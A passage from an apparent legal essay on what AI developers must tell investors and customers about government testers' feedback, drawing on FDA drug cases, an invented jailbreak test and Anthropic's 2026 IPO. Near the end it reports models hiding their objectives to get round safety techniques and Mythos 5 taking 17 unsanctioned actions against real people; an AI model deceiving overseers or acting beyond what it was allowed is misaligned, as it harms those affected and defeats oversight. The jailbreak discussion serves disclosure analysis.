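Investors learned of both in September 2010, when the FDA published a briefing document for its outside advisers. The advisers voted 9–5 against approval. The FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012, but in 2020 the maker withdrew it at the agency's request, after a long trial found slightly more cancers among people taking it. Neither decision shows whether Arena's statements in 2009 were misleading, because that depends on what Arena knew then.

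A district court dismissed the investors' lawsuit because it thought Arena and the FDA had a good-faith scientific dispute, so the investors had not shown enough reason to infer an intent to deceive. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2016), usually called *Schueneman v. Arena*. It held that once Arena had cited animal studies to support the drug's safety, it had to disclose the study that suggested otherwise. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit* (2016) also traces the duty to Arena's choice to discuss the animal studies, which suggests that Arena might have avoided the duty by relying on human trials alone.

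Orrick's *Ninth Circuit Smells a Rat and Reinstates Claim* concludes that a company that promotes its test results must also disclose the FDA's concerns about them, even if it reasonably considers those concerns unfounded. This is a sensible warning, though the judges decided only that the lawsuit against Arena could continue. Arena later settled for $24 million, so no jury decided whether it had committed fraud.

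### AVEO's account of one FDA meeting

The SEC's 2016 case against AVEO Pharmaceuticals is even closer to an AI developer's position, because AVEO told investors about the regulator's feedback but left part of it out. AVEO was developing tivozanib, a kidney cancer drug. In the main trial, patients on tivozanib went longer before their cancer worsened than patients on an existing treatment, but they tended to die sooner.

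At a private meeting in May 2012, FDA staff expressed concern about the deaths and recommended that AVEO run another trial. In August, AVEO told investors that the FDA was concerned about survival in the trial and would consider the matter when reviewing the drug. AVEO did not mention the recommendation. In January 2013, it raised about $53 million by selling stock.

The FDA revealed its recommendation on 30 April 2013, and AVEO's stock fell 31%. Two days later, the agency's advisers voted 13–1 against the drug, tivozanib, and the FDA rejected it that June. The FDA did not approve it until 2021, after AVEO had run another trial.

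AVEO paid $4 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying the allegations. Its former chief financial officer, David Johnston, fought the case. A jury found him liable in 2018, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2021.

AVEO told investors that the FDA had a concern, but left out that FDA staff had already advised the company to run another trial. Investors could therefore reasonably think the FDA might still accept the existing trial. Another one would take years and a lot of money.

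### What separates the three cases

The FDA also made a strong recommendation in the Sanofi case, and the company lawfully kept it private. So a company doesn't always have to disclose a regulator's recommendation. The duty to disclose depends mostly on how the missing fact relates to what the company chose to say.

The closer a company's statement comes to the subject of a regulator's feedback, the more of that feedback it has to include. Sanofi and Genzyme gave their own forecasts and praised the drug's results without describing what the FDA thought of the trial design. Arena cited animal studies as evidence of safety but left out the animal study that had worried the FDA. AVEO described the FDA's position but omitted its most important part.

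Whether a partial summary is misleading also depends on what the regulator said. The FDA had told Genzyme that very strong results could solve the problem, so Genzyme's optimism was compatible with the feedback. FDA staff had told AVEO that the solution was another trial, which AVEO had not run.

Finally, Sanofi's investors could work out much of the missing information from the public record. They knew that the trials were single-blind and that the FDA preferred double-blind ones. The public had no comparable way to learn about Arena's rats or AVEO's meeting.

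These distinctions don't fully reconcile the cases. An investor who read that Lemtrada had a 90% chance of approval probably wouldn't have guessed that the FDA had spent years criticizing its trials. Another court might have treated that estimate more like AVEO's statement, so a developer shouldn't treat *Sanofi* as general permission to keep feedback private.

### An invented test with 24 failures in 200 runs

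Suppose a government tester tries to defeat a model's safeguards 200 times before release and succeeds 24 times, or 12%. The tester finds the fault responsible and advises the developer to delay the release until the fault is fixed and the model has been retested. The developer fixes the fault but releases the model on schedule, without a retest. The results matter to investors, and the developer is free to publish them. The developer could describe the test in at least five ways.

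If the developer said nothing about the test, then under *Macquarie* an investor could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over the silence alone. The developer would still have to comply with AI laws such as SB 53. It would also lose that protection from suit if it discussed the safeguards or outside testing elsewhere, because a sentence in a blog post can create a half-truth even if the system card doesn't mention the tester.

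The developer could write that the model was "tested by the government before release". This is true, and a well-informed investor might take it to mean only that a tester had access to the model. But people are used to governments testing products such as medicines in order to approve them, so many readers would assume that the model had passed. How strongly the sentence suggests this depends on where it appears. It is probably not misleading in a system card, next to an explanation that the tester doesn't approve models. It probably is misleading in a sales presentation, under the heading "Why you can trust our model", because the tester had advised the developer not to release the model yet.

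The same reasoning applies when the results are classified, as in the power station example. If the developer mentions such a test at all, it should add that the testing did not amount to approval.

The developer could write that "the tester's findings informed our safeguards". This is also true, since the fix came from the findings, but it is the most misleading of the five accounts. Like AVEO, the developer discusses the feedback but leaves out the advice that mattered most. A reader would probably think the tester found a problem and the developer dealt with it as the tester wanted. The developer could argue that "informed" is too vague to count as a promise. That argument would be stronger for a statement of general optimism like "we feel good about safety", but this sentence describes how the company responded to a particular tester.

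The developer could write "we believe the safeguards are robust". Under *Omnicare*, this opinion is misleading if the developer has barely tested the fix, even if its managers sincerely believe it, because investors would expect a company to check before making such a claim.

The case is closer if the developer ran thousands of its own attacks on the repaired model and all of them failed. The developer could then argue that the 12% result comes from an older version, and that the tester never said the new safeguards were weak. It might also cite *Sanofi*, where the regulator's doubts did not rule out optimism. But the FDA had told Genzyme what would overcome its doubts, and the drug did show a large effect. Here the tester asked for a retest before release and the developer skipped it, which investors would want to know unless the developer's own tests were very thorough.

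Lastly, it could publish a full summary:

> A government tester got past the safeguards of a pre-release version in 24 of 200 runs (12%). We have fixed the fault it used. The tester advised us to delay the release until someone had retested the fix. We tested the fix ourselves and decided not to wait. The tester has not tested the released version.

This account should not mislead anyone about the test, provided the developer did test the fix and describes those tests accurately. It reveals nothing that would help an attacker. The developer doesn't have to agree with the tester and could add its reasons for going ahead. A developer might prefer one of the other four accounts because this one would look worse.

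### Five ways to mislead with true statements

The example contains several kinds of misleading summary, and small changes to it produce others. In the table, the tester examined a June version of the model and the developer released a July version. Every statement in the second column is true.

| What misleads | The developer's statement | What readers may wrongly conclude | What would correct it |
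|---|---|---|---|
| Implied approval | "The government tested our model before we launched it." | The model passed, or the tester agreed to the launch. | "The tester does not approve models, and it advised us to wait." |
| A missing recommendation | "The tester found a fault in our safeguards, and we fixed it." | The tester wanted nothing else. | "It also advised us to delay the release until someone had retested the fix." |
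| A result from another version | "The tester got past our safeguards in only 12% of runs." | The rate applies to the model that customers use. | "The tester used the June version. It has not tested the July version." |
| A missing denominator | "The tester got past our safeguards 24 times." | The safeguards nearly always worked, or nearly always failed. | "It made 200 attempts." |
| An untested fix | "We have fixed the fault." | Someone has confirmed that the fix works. | "Nobody outside the company has tested the fix." |

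A reader can't judge the number of successes without knowing the total number of attempts. Twenty-four successes would be 50% of 48 attempts but 1% of 2,400. A developer with an embarrassing rate might publish only the count, while one with a high count from a very large test might prefer to publish the percentage.

Even an accurate percentage can mislead. The developer could write that its safeguards "held in 88% of runs", but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so this figure is rough, but it shows why readers need to know whether a "run" was a single request or a long series of them.

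A test result from June can mislead readers about the July version of a model in either direction. If the July version has better safeguards, the June result makes it look worse than it is, and the developer will readily explain this. If the developer has since loosened a filter that annoyed customers, the June result makes the July version look safer than it is. A developer that mentions the change of version only when this helps it is telling a half-truth whenever it leaves the change out.

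"We have fixed the fault" may honestly describe what the engineers did, but most readers will take it to mean that the fix works. Whether they should believe that depends heavily on how much the fix was tested. If the fix had achieved nothing and the failure rate was still 12%, 20 new attempts would produce no failures about 8% of the time, so a clean result in 20 attempts is weak evidence. A clean result in 200 attempts is much stronger evidence because it would be very unlikely at a 12% rate, but it would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1.5%.

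Other text in the same document can sometimes correct a misleading sentence, because the Supreme Court expects investors to read a statement in light of the text around it. An explanation in the next paragraph should usually be enough. It is less clear whether a result deep in a long system card corrects a reassuring overview. OpenAI might have to argue that it does in the case of AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra. Such a result almost certainly doesn't correct a separate sales presentation that never mentions the card.

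### How developers could defend a partial account

A developer with unpublished feedback would probably start by citing *Sanofi*. It might argue that its investors are sophisticated and know that companies and testers discuss problems before a release and don't always agree. This is a good argument about the existence of some criticism, because nobody who invests in a leading AI company should be surprised that AISI found another jailbreak.

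But the investors in *Sanofi* could also consult years of public FDA guidance to learn what the agency wanted from a trial. Investors in AI have much less information, because the American testing framework and most of the testing agreements are unpublished. An investor can't easily know whether testers often advise delay, or whether developers usually follow the advice. If such advice is rare, it resembles the unusual request that made Arena's silence harder to defend. The argument is also weaker when the audience is broader. Professional investors bought Sanofi's complicated rights, but a public offering of an AI company's shares would attract many ordinary people.

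A developer could also argue that feedback is provisional. A tester may misunderstand a system, use an old version, or change its mind after talking to the developer's engineers. If a developer had to publish every early concern, investors might overreact to problems that disappeared a week later. This is a good reason to leave out a concern that the tester has withdrawn.

Being provisional is a weaker reason to leave out a finding that still stands when the model is released. The FDA eventually approves or rejects a drug, so its interim comments lead to a public decision. CAISI and AISI never make such a decision. Their last private message before a release may be the closest they come to a verdict, and a developer that calls it provisional would have to explain what was supposed to come next. In the invented example, the next step was a retest, which the developer chose not to wait for.

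A developer's most general defence is that companies don't have to report every fact that counts against them. Both *Omnicare* and *Sanofi* support this, and it could cover much of what testers report. If one member of a testing team doubted a filter but the final report supported it, those doubts resemble the junior lawyer's doubts in *Omnicare*, which a company may leave out. A developer could also omit a minor fault that appeared once in 200 runs, or technical advice that it replaced with an equally good solution.

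The defence works less well when the omitted fact is the tester's own conclusion, as in the invented example, where the tester as a body advised the developer to wait. A developer that disagrees can publish the advice and explain why it went ahead, or, as far as the AI laws allow, make no claim about the tester or the safeguards. But it can't safely use the tester's name to reassure investors while leaving out the tester's advice.

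## What investors must be told

A developer that leaves a fact out of its account of a government test is liable to investors only if that fact is material. Whether it is material depends on what the government's feedback means for the company's business, which is separate from how dangerous the model is. A developer's other duties depend on whether it is raising money privately, selling shares to the public for the first time, or already listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic was in all three positions in 2026.

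### What makes a fact material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what two companies left out of a document asking shareholders to approve a deal. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered any fact an investor *might* find important, because it feared companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

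Government feedback often concerns something that may never happen, such as a delay or a ban. The Supreme Court dealt with uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. It argued that talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on a price and structure. The Court rejected that argument and held that materiality depends on both how probable an event is and how large its effect on the company would be. Even an unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough.

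The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a numerical cut-off for materiality in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx made a cold remedy called Zicam, which accounted for about 70% of its sales. Some users had reported losing their sense of smell, and Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably care about it too. It added that a handful of complaints isn't automatically material, because their source, content and context matter.

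The same reasoning applies to AI tests, which often have few runs. Even 2 successful break-ins in 10 attempts could be material if they might lead an official to delay the launch.

Accountants have a rule of thumb that an error below 5% isn't material. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on it alone. A smaller error can be material if, for instance, it turns a loss into a profit or hides an unlawful payment.

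### A worked example of a 60-day delay

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and expects its next model to add $12 billion a year. Its managers put the chance of a 60-day delay at 5%. A government tester then finds a serious weakness and advises the company to wait, and the managers raise their estimate to 40%.

If the new revenue would have come in evenly, the cost of a delay is:

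$12 billion × 60/365 = $1.97 billion, or 4.9% of yearly revenue.

The feedback raised the expected loss from 5% of that amount, about $0.10 billion, to 40%, about $0.79 billion. The increase of about $0.69 billion equals 1.7% of yearly revenue.

These percentages, the first of which is just under the accountants' 5%, look small because they compare the loss with a full year's revenue. If the delay fell within one quarter with revenue of $10 billion, the company would lose almost 20% of that quarter's revenue.

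Much of a developer's spending also continues during a delay. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A $1.97 billion delay could easily move a company with margins like these from profit to loss.

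The estimate could also be too high. Customers might keep paying for the old model and switch two months later, so some of the revenue would only be delayed. The estimate could be too low if a competitor launched first and kept the customers.

The share price could react much more strongly than revenue, because investors in a fast-growing company mostly pay for future growth. If the market values the developer at $1 trillion, a 1% fall costs shareholders $10 billion, more than 14 times the added expected loss.

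On these numbers, the feedback is probably material if the developer has announced a launch date, because an investor would want to know that the developer now has a 40% chance of missing it. If the developer hasn't announced a date, it can more plausibly argue that investors already expect launches to slip.

### Consequences beyond the delay

Unlikely but severe outcomes also count under *Basic*. If the tester's finding created a 2% chance that the government would block the model for a year, that risk would add another $0.24 billion to the expected loss. Before June 2026, an investor might have dismissed such an order as unrealistic.

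A test finding can also affect insurance, lawsuits and government contracts. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. If a tester shows that such an incident is more likely than the company had believed, the company itself bears most of the extra risk.

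Testers' feedback can also matter because of what it reveals about managers. If managers have told investors that they always follow testers' advice, ignoring it once may be important even if the advice concerned a minor fault. This risk is greater for a company that markets itself as the careful developer than for one that has never made such a claim.

On the other hand, a tester's most disturbing finding may not be material. A company could learn that an experimental model deceives its users, then abandon the model at little cost and lose no business. The finding would greatly interest safety researchers, but securities law protects investors, so it may not require the company to disclose it.

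### Raising money in private

Leading AI developers have raised large sums without going public. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to a passage from its S-1 quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

US companies usually raise private money under Regulation D, a set of exemptions from the duty to register share sales with the SEC. If the buyers are all "accredited" investors, mainly institutions and wealthy people, the law requires hardly any disclosure. The company files a short notice listing details such as its executives' names and the amount it is raising, but nothing about its products' safety.

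Rule 10b-5 still applies to whatever the company tells these investors. The best-known example is the blood-testing company Theranos, which never went public. In 2018 the SEC accused it of raising more than $700 million through false claims, including one that the US military had used its technology in Afghanistan. The SEC also alleged that Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told investors the company was seeking FDA approval voluntarily, although the FDA had told her approval was necessary. Theranos and Holmes settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations.

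Large private investors can ask for information the law doesn't require. A fund could request every written finding from CAISI and AISI on the developer's unreleased models, and ask the developer to promise in the contract that the set is complete. The developer could refuse, perhaps because a testing agreement prevents disclosure, but it could not withhold findings and still truthfully make that promise. Smaller investors rarely have the bargaining power to ask.

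### The S-1 and Section 11

A company that sells shares to the public must publish an S-1. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the S-1 to describe the material factors that make the investment risky, and Item 303 requires it to describe known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. The SEC has explained that "reasonably likely" is a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote", so a 40% chance of delay should meet it.

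Neither item mentions government testers, so a developer must disclose their feedback only when it contributes to a risk or uncertainty that the rules cover. Even then, it can sometimes describe the problem without naming the tester. In the worked example, the developer might write that it has found a serious weakness and may need to delay its next model. Investors would learn about the possible delay but not that a government body had advised it. That omission would matter if the company planned to overrule the advice.

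Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes errors in an S-1 much riskier for a company than errors elsewhere. Buyers can sue if the company leaves out a material fact that the rules required, even if it wrote nothing on the subject. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so an underwriter has good reason to ask for the testers' letters.

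Section 11 applies to the S-1 as it stands when it takes effect, normally just before the company sets the final price. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026 and set its price on 18 November. If a tester had sent Anthropic a serious warning between those dates, the company might have had to amend the S-1, but a warning that arrived in December could not make the November version misleading.

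Section 11 damages are also limited because they are measured from the price the investor paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. Suppose the price falls to $90 after a newspaper reveals that Anthropic had hidden a tester's objection. Someone who bought at the opening price and sold at $90 would lose $21.50 a share but recover nothing under Section 11, because $90 is still above the offering price.

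Buyers must also show that their own shares came from the registered sale, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). This is simple for people who bought directly in the offering but often impossible for those who bought on the exchange after other shares had entered the market. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, which would make it difficult almost immediately to show where shares came from.

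### A company that is already listed

A listed company must file annual and quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K within days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive. The SEC's list of those events doesn't include receiving private advice from a government tester.

Federal securities law doesn't require listed companies to announce all material news immediately. A listed developer can keep quiet about a tester's objection until its next report, as long as its other statements don't become misleading. It can also answer questions with "no comment", which the Supreme Court treated in *Basic* as much the same as silence. Nasdaq's rules are stricter and generally require prompt disclosure of material information, with exceptions. But the exchange enforces those rules, and courts have generally not let investors sue over them.

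Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, covers selective disclosure. If a listed company's senior executives deliberately give material private information to an analyst or to a shareholder who may trade on it, the company must tell everyone at the same time. If they do so by accident, it must tell everyone promptly, usually within 24 hours. So a chief executive can't privately warn a fund manager that AISI wants a launch delayed while other shareholders still expect it on time.

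The rule doesn't cover people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. This matters for Anthropic because, according to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Both also do business with the company and may need to know about a model's weaknesses for technical reasons. They can be told under a confidentiality agreement, but insider-trading law would limit what they could do with the information. If a damaging test report is material, an employee who has read it is also barred from selling shares before the news is public.

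The table compares the three positions.

| | Selling shares privately | First sale to the public | Already listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required documents | A short notice to the SEC | An S-1, including risks and known uncertainties | Annual and quarterly reports, and prompt reports of certain events |
| Main basis for investors' claims | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11, besides Rule 10b-5 | Rule 10b-5 |
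| Intent | Investors must prove it | Not needed under Section 11 | Investors must prove it |
| Reliance | Each investor must usually prove it | Usually not needed under Section 11 | Courts usually presume it |
| Liability for silence alone | Not under Rule 10b-5(b) | Yes, if the rules required the fact | Not under Rule 10b-5(b) |
| Statutory safe harbour for forecasts | No | No | Yes, within limits |

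A company can be in two of these positions in the same week. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic raised $26 billion in a private placement with AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal. Those six companies did not buy registered shares, so they would normally have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and their contracts. An investor who bought shares in the public offering could sue under Section 11.

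### Proving intent, reliance and loss

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company acted with intent to deceive or, in most courts, with extreme recklessness. They need evidence at the start of the case, usually before they can demand internal documents. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in their complaint must suggest intent at least as strongly as they suggest any innocent explanation.

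Suppose a finance director tells investors that outside testers raised no concerns. If AISI's letter advising delay was in her inbox, a court could readily infer that she intended to mislead them. If the letter had reached only the safety team, she might have made an honest mistake, although investors could ask why she made the claim without checking. If the same false claim appeared in an S-1, the company could be liable under Section 11 whether or not she knew about the letter.

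Investors also have to show that they relied on the misleading statement. Few shareholders read system cards, so most class actions would fail if courts required each investor to prove reliance. Under *Basic*, courts presume that the price of shares traded in an efficient market reflects public statements, and that investors rely on that price. A company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement didn't affect the price. Investors in a private company normally don't get the presumption, because its shares don't trade in an efficient market.

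Finally, the deception must have caused a loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price isn't enough by itself. Investors usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out, and exclude the part of the fall that other news caused. If a developer's shares fall 20% on the day an objection becomes public and similar companies' shares fall 5%, the objection may explain roughly 15 percentage points of the fall.

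Secrecy can protect a developer from lawsuits as well as from bad publicity. If nobody ever reveals the tester's objection, the price of the developer's securities may never fall because of it, and investors will then have no loss to claim. The SEC can bring a case more easily because it doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. For some claims about misleading statements in a sale of securities, it only has to prove negligence.

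### Forecasts and the safe harbour

In 1995, Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts because it worried that fear of lawsuits would stop companies from making them. A listed company isn't liable to private investors for a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

The protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings or private companies that don't file SEC reports, so Anthropic could not use it in its S-1. However, courts have separately held that specific warnings can make a forecast harmless.

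The protection for forecasts doesn't cover statements of present fact either. A company that says "We expect to launch in March" is making a forecast, but if it adds "Government testers have completed their review," it is stating a fact and leaving out another, that the testers advised against launching in March. A warning must also be specific to be meaningful. Telling investors that "testing may cause delays" does little to correct a forecast if a tester has already recommended a delay.

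### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and announced it that day. It filed publicly in October, sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and began trading on 19 November. Its fully diluted value, which counts shares that employees and others may receive later, reached around $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

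Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for retail investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That could be as much as $16 billion of stock, so Anthropic could not easily argue, as Sanofi did, that its buyers were experts.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For an investor considering test results, the more useful warning is that Anthropic's models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. The company also acknowledged that it might have too little time to evaluate new models, according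 to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

In a related admission quoted by Nolan, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It said its ability to measure their alignment (whether they reliably pursue the aims their developers intend) "may decline as a result". If a company doubts its own measurements, an independent tester's findings become more important to investors. But these warnings can't replace such findings, because an investor who reads that safety work may fall behind still doesn't know whether a tester advised Anthropic to delay a particular model.

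Critics disagree about how frank the prospectus is. *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report carried by Mint, called the warning about humanity extraordinary. Reuters had seen the prospectus before it was public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to look like a normal company. Both views are reasonable, because the warning is drastic but brief, and most of the 93 pages cover more ordinary problems.

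Mowshowitz also read the S-1 as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but not as committing it to slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry did too. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident in their safety, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

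The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its own safety work before each release. If investors sued over his statement, Anthropic would object that it was too general to rely on, and courts often dismiss lawsuits over corporate promises of good behaviour on that ground. But his promise is more definite than most. If Anthropic had already decided to overrule a tester who wanted more time, investors could argue that the promise hid this decision.

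Moran also mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. That accusation does not concern what Anthropic told its shareholders.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted organizations. According to Quartz, Anthropic said before the launch that the US government, AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak.

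On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence (FutureSearch, 2026). Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to its notice (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

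Anthropic's statement about the testers could be accurate, because a bypass can work for certain requests without being a universal jailbreak. The public record also doesn't show when Anthropic learned of Amazon's method. But investors can learn little from "no universal jailbreak", since a narrower weakness was enough for the government to act, and the company lost both models for 19 days. If Anthropic had repeated the testers' result to investors in October without mentioning Amazon's report, it would have given them a half-truth.

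According to the Reuters report that Mint carried, Anthropic disclosed the June order, its decision to disable the models for all customers and the later lifting of the order. It warned that the government might take similar action again. It also described Trump's February instruction that federal agencies stop using its models, and the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

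Government contracts provided less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so it could have treated these disputes as immaterial if it had considered only lost government sales. It instead warned of damage to its standing with commercial customers, partners and investors. SpaceX had warned mainly that it could lose existing and future business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Anthropic's broader approach is the right one for a developer with unfavourable government feedback, because the developer may lose far more money if banks, hospitals and foreign customers react badly than if it loses a federal contract.

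Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer in that position might hesitate to publish a tester's criticism because officials could use it against the company. The worry is understandable, but it also suggests that the criticism is material.

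### When "could" means "already has"

In most risk factors, companies warn that something "could" happen, which may mislead investors if it already has. The two leading cases come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a San Francisco address, so investors might well sue the company there.

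In 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. It fixed the fault but told neither users nor investors. Staff had warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports in which it said its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy failures could damage its business.

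The Ninth Circuit let investors' claims over those reports continue in *In re Alphabet* (2021). It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as purely hypothetical when it has already materialized. It also rejected Alphabet's argument that the repair had ended the matter, because Google's business depended on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The court's view of the repair is especially relevant to AI developers. After a company fixes a jailbreak, investors may still care that the weakness existed for months, that criminals may have used it, or that officials now trust the company less, even if the company thinks it has nothing left to disclose.

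Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Investors sued, and Facebook argued that the warning was accurate because no harm to its business had yet followed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that the warning could mislead investors about whether improper access had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it. Facebook separately paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over similar allegations.

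Not all courts agree with this approach. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan and other states, ruled for Yum, the owner of KFC. Yum had warned that food safety problems could hurt its business, although tests had already found drug residues in some of its Chinese chicken. The judges reasoned that people read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present. This reasoning has some merit, since nobody reads "a fire could damage our factory" as a promise that no fire has ever happened there. But it is much weaker when the company knows about a serious recent event that would change investors' view of how likely the risk is.

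Anthropic's description of the export restrictions meets the stricter standard because the company first told investors what had happened and then warned that it could happen again. According to Nolan, Anthropic also wrote that criminals had "already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI.

Anthropic's warning about models acting on their own is a harder case. CBS News summarised it as a risk that models could act against a user's original intent, such as by accessing other organisations' systems. In AISI's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 had already taken 17 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. If Anthropic had presented such behaviour only as a possibility, investors could cite *Alphabet*. Anthropic could answer that the incident was already part of the total mix of information because AISI had published it almost three months before the S-1, but it could not make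 that argument about a private finding.

A developer that has received private feedback from government testers can usually avoid misleading investors by adding one sentence. For example, the warning "Government testers may find weaknesses that delay our products" becomes accurate if the company continues, "In October, one advised us to delay our next model, and we have not yet decided whether to do so."

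### The SEC's cases over false AI claims

The SEC has brought several cases over claims about AI, mostly against small companies. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle allegations that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto claimed the system eliminated the need for workers to take orders, when people had to help with most orders. Presto paid no fine, partly because it had cooperated.

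The most serious allegations concerned Nate, a private shopping app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere had completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors said the automation rate was effectively zero, though investors had heard figures above 90%.

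These cases confirm that existing fraud law covers AI companies, including private ones. But a case about hidden safety feedback would be harder. Saniger allegedly made a false statement about what his product could do at the time. Investigators could compare the claim with company records, and the product's failure to work as described obviously mattered to its value.

A developer that hides a tester's advice may have made no false statement. Its model may work as advertised, and the problem may even be that the model is too capable. The SEC would have to find a statement that the omission made misleading, obtain feedback that may be confidential or classified, and show that investors would have cared about a harm or delay that might never happen. The developer could also reply that its own experts sincerely disagreed with the tester. That defense would be hard for Saniger to make, because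 whether people in the Philippines were processing the orders is a question of fact.

The two kinds of deception can occur together. A developer might tell investors that its model found more software flaws than any competitor's in a government test, but omit that the same testers got past its safeguards in an hour. The high score would be accurate and would help sell shares. It would also make the missing result more important, because the better a model is at finding flaws, the more damage someone can do with it once its safeguards fail.

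## What customers and users must be told

Customers and investors may need different facts about the same test. A fault that exposes a clinic's patient records might be too small to matter to the shareholders of a trillion-dollar developer, but it could stop the clinic from buying the model. Consumer law covers what the developer tells the clinic. Product liability law may also require the developer to warn the clinic about dangers, including some it discovers after the sale.

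### Deception without intent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) defined a deceptive claim or omission as one that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. It doesn't have to prove injury either (Fair, 2019).

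If reasonable consumers could read a sentence in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC ignores far-fetched readings, such as the belief that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a developer can assume more knowledge in a system card for engineers than in an advertisement for a phone app.

Materiality is easier to show in an FTC case than in an investor's lawsuit. The FTC generally treats safety information as material, and it wrote in 1983 that another agency's finding about a product may be material too. Adverse feedback from CAISI could be material on both grounds.

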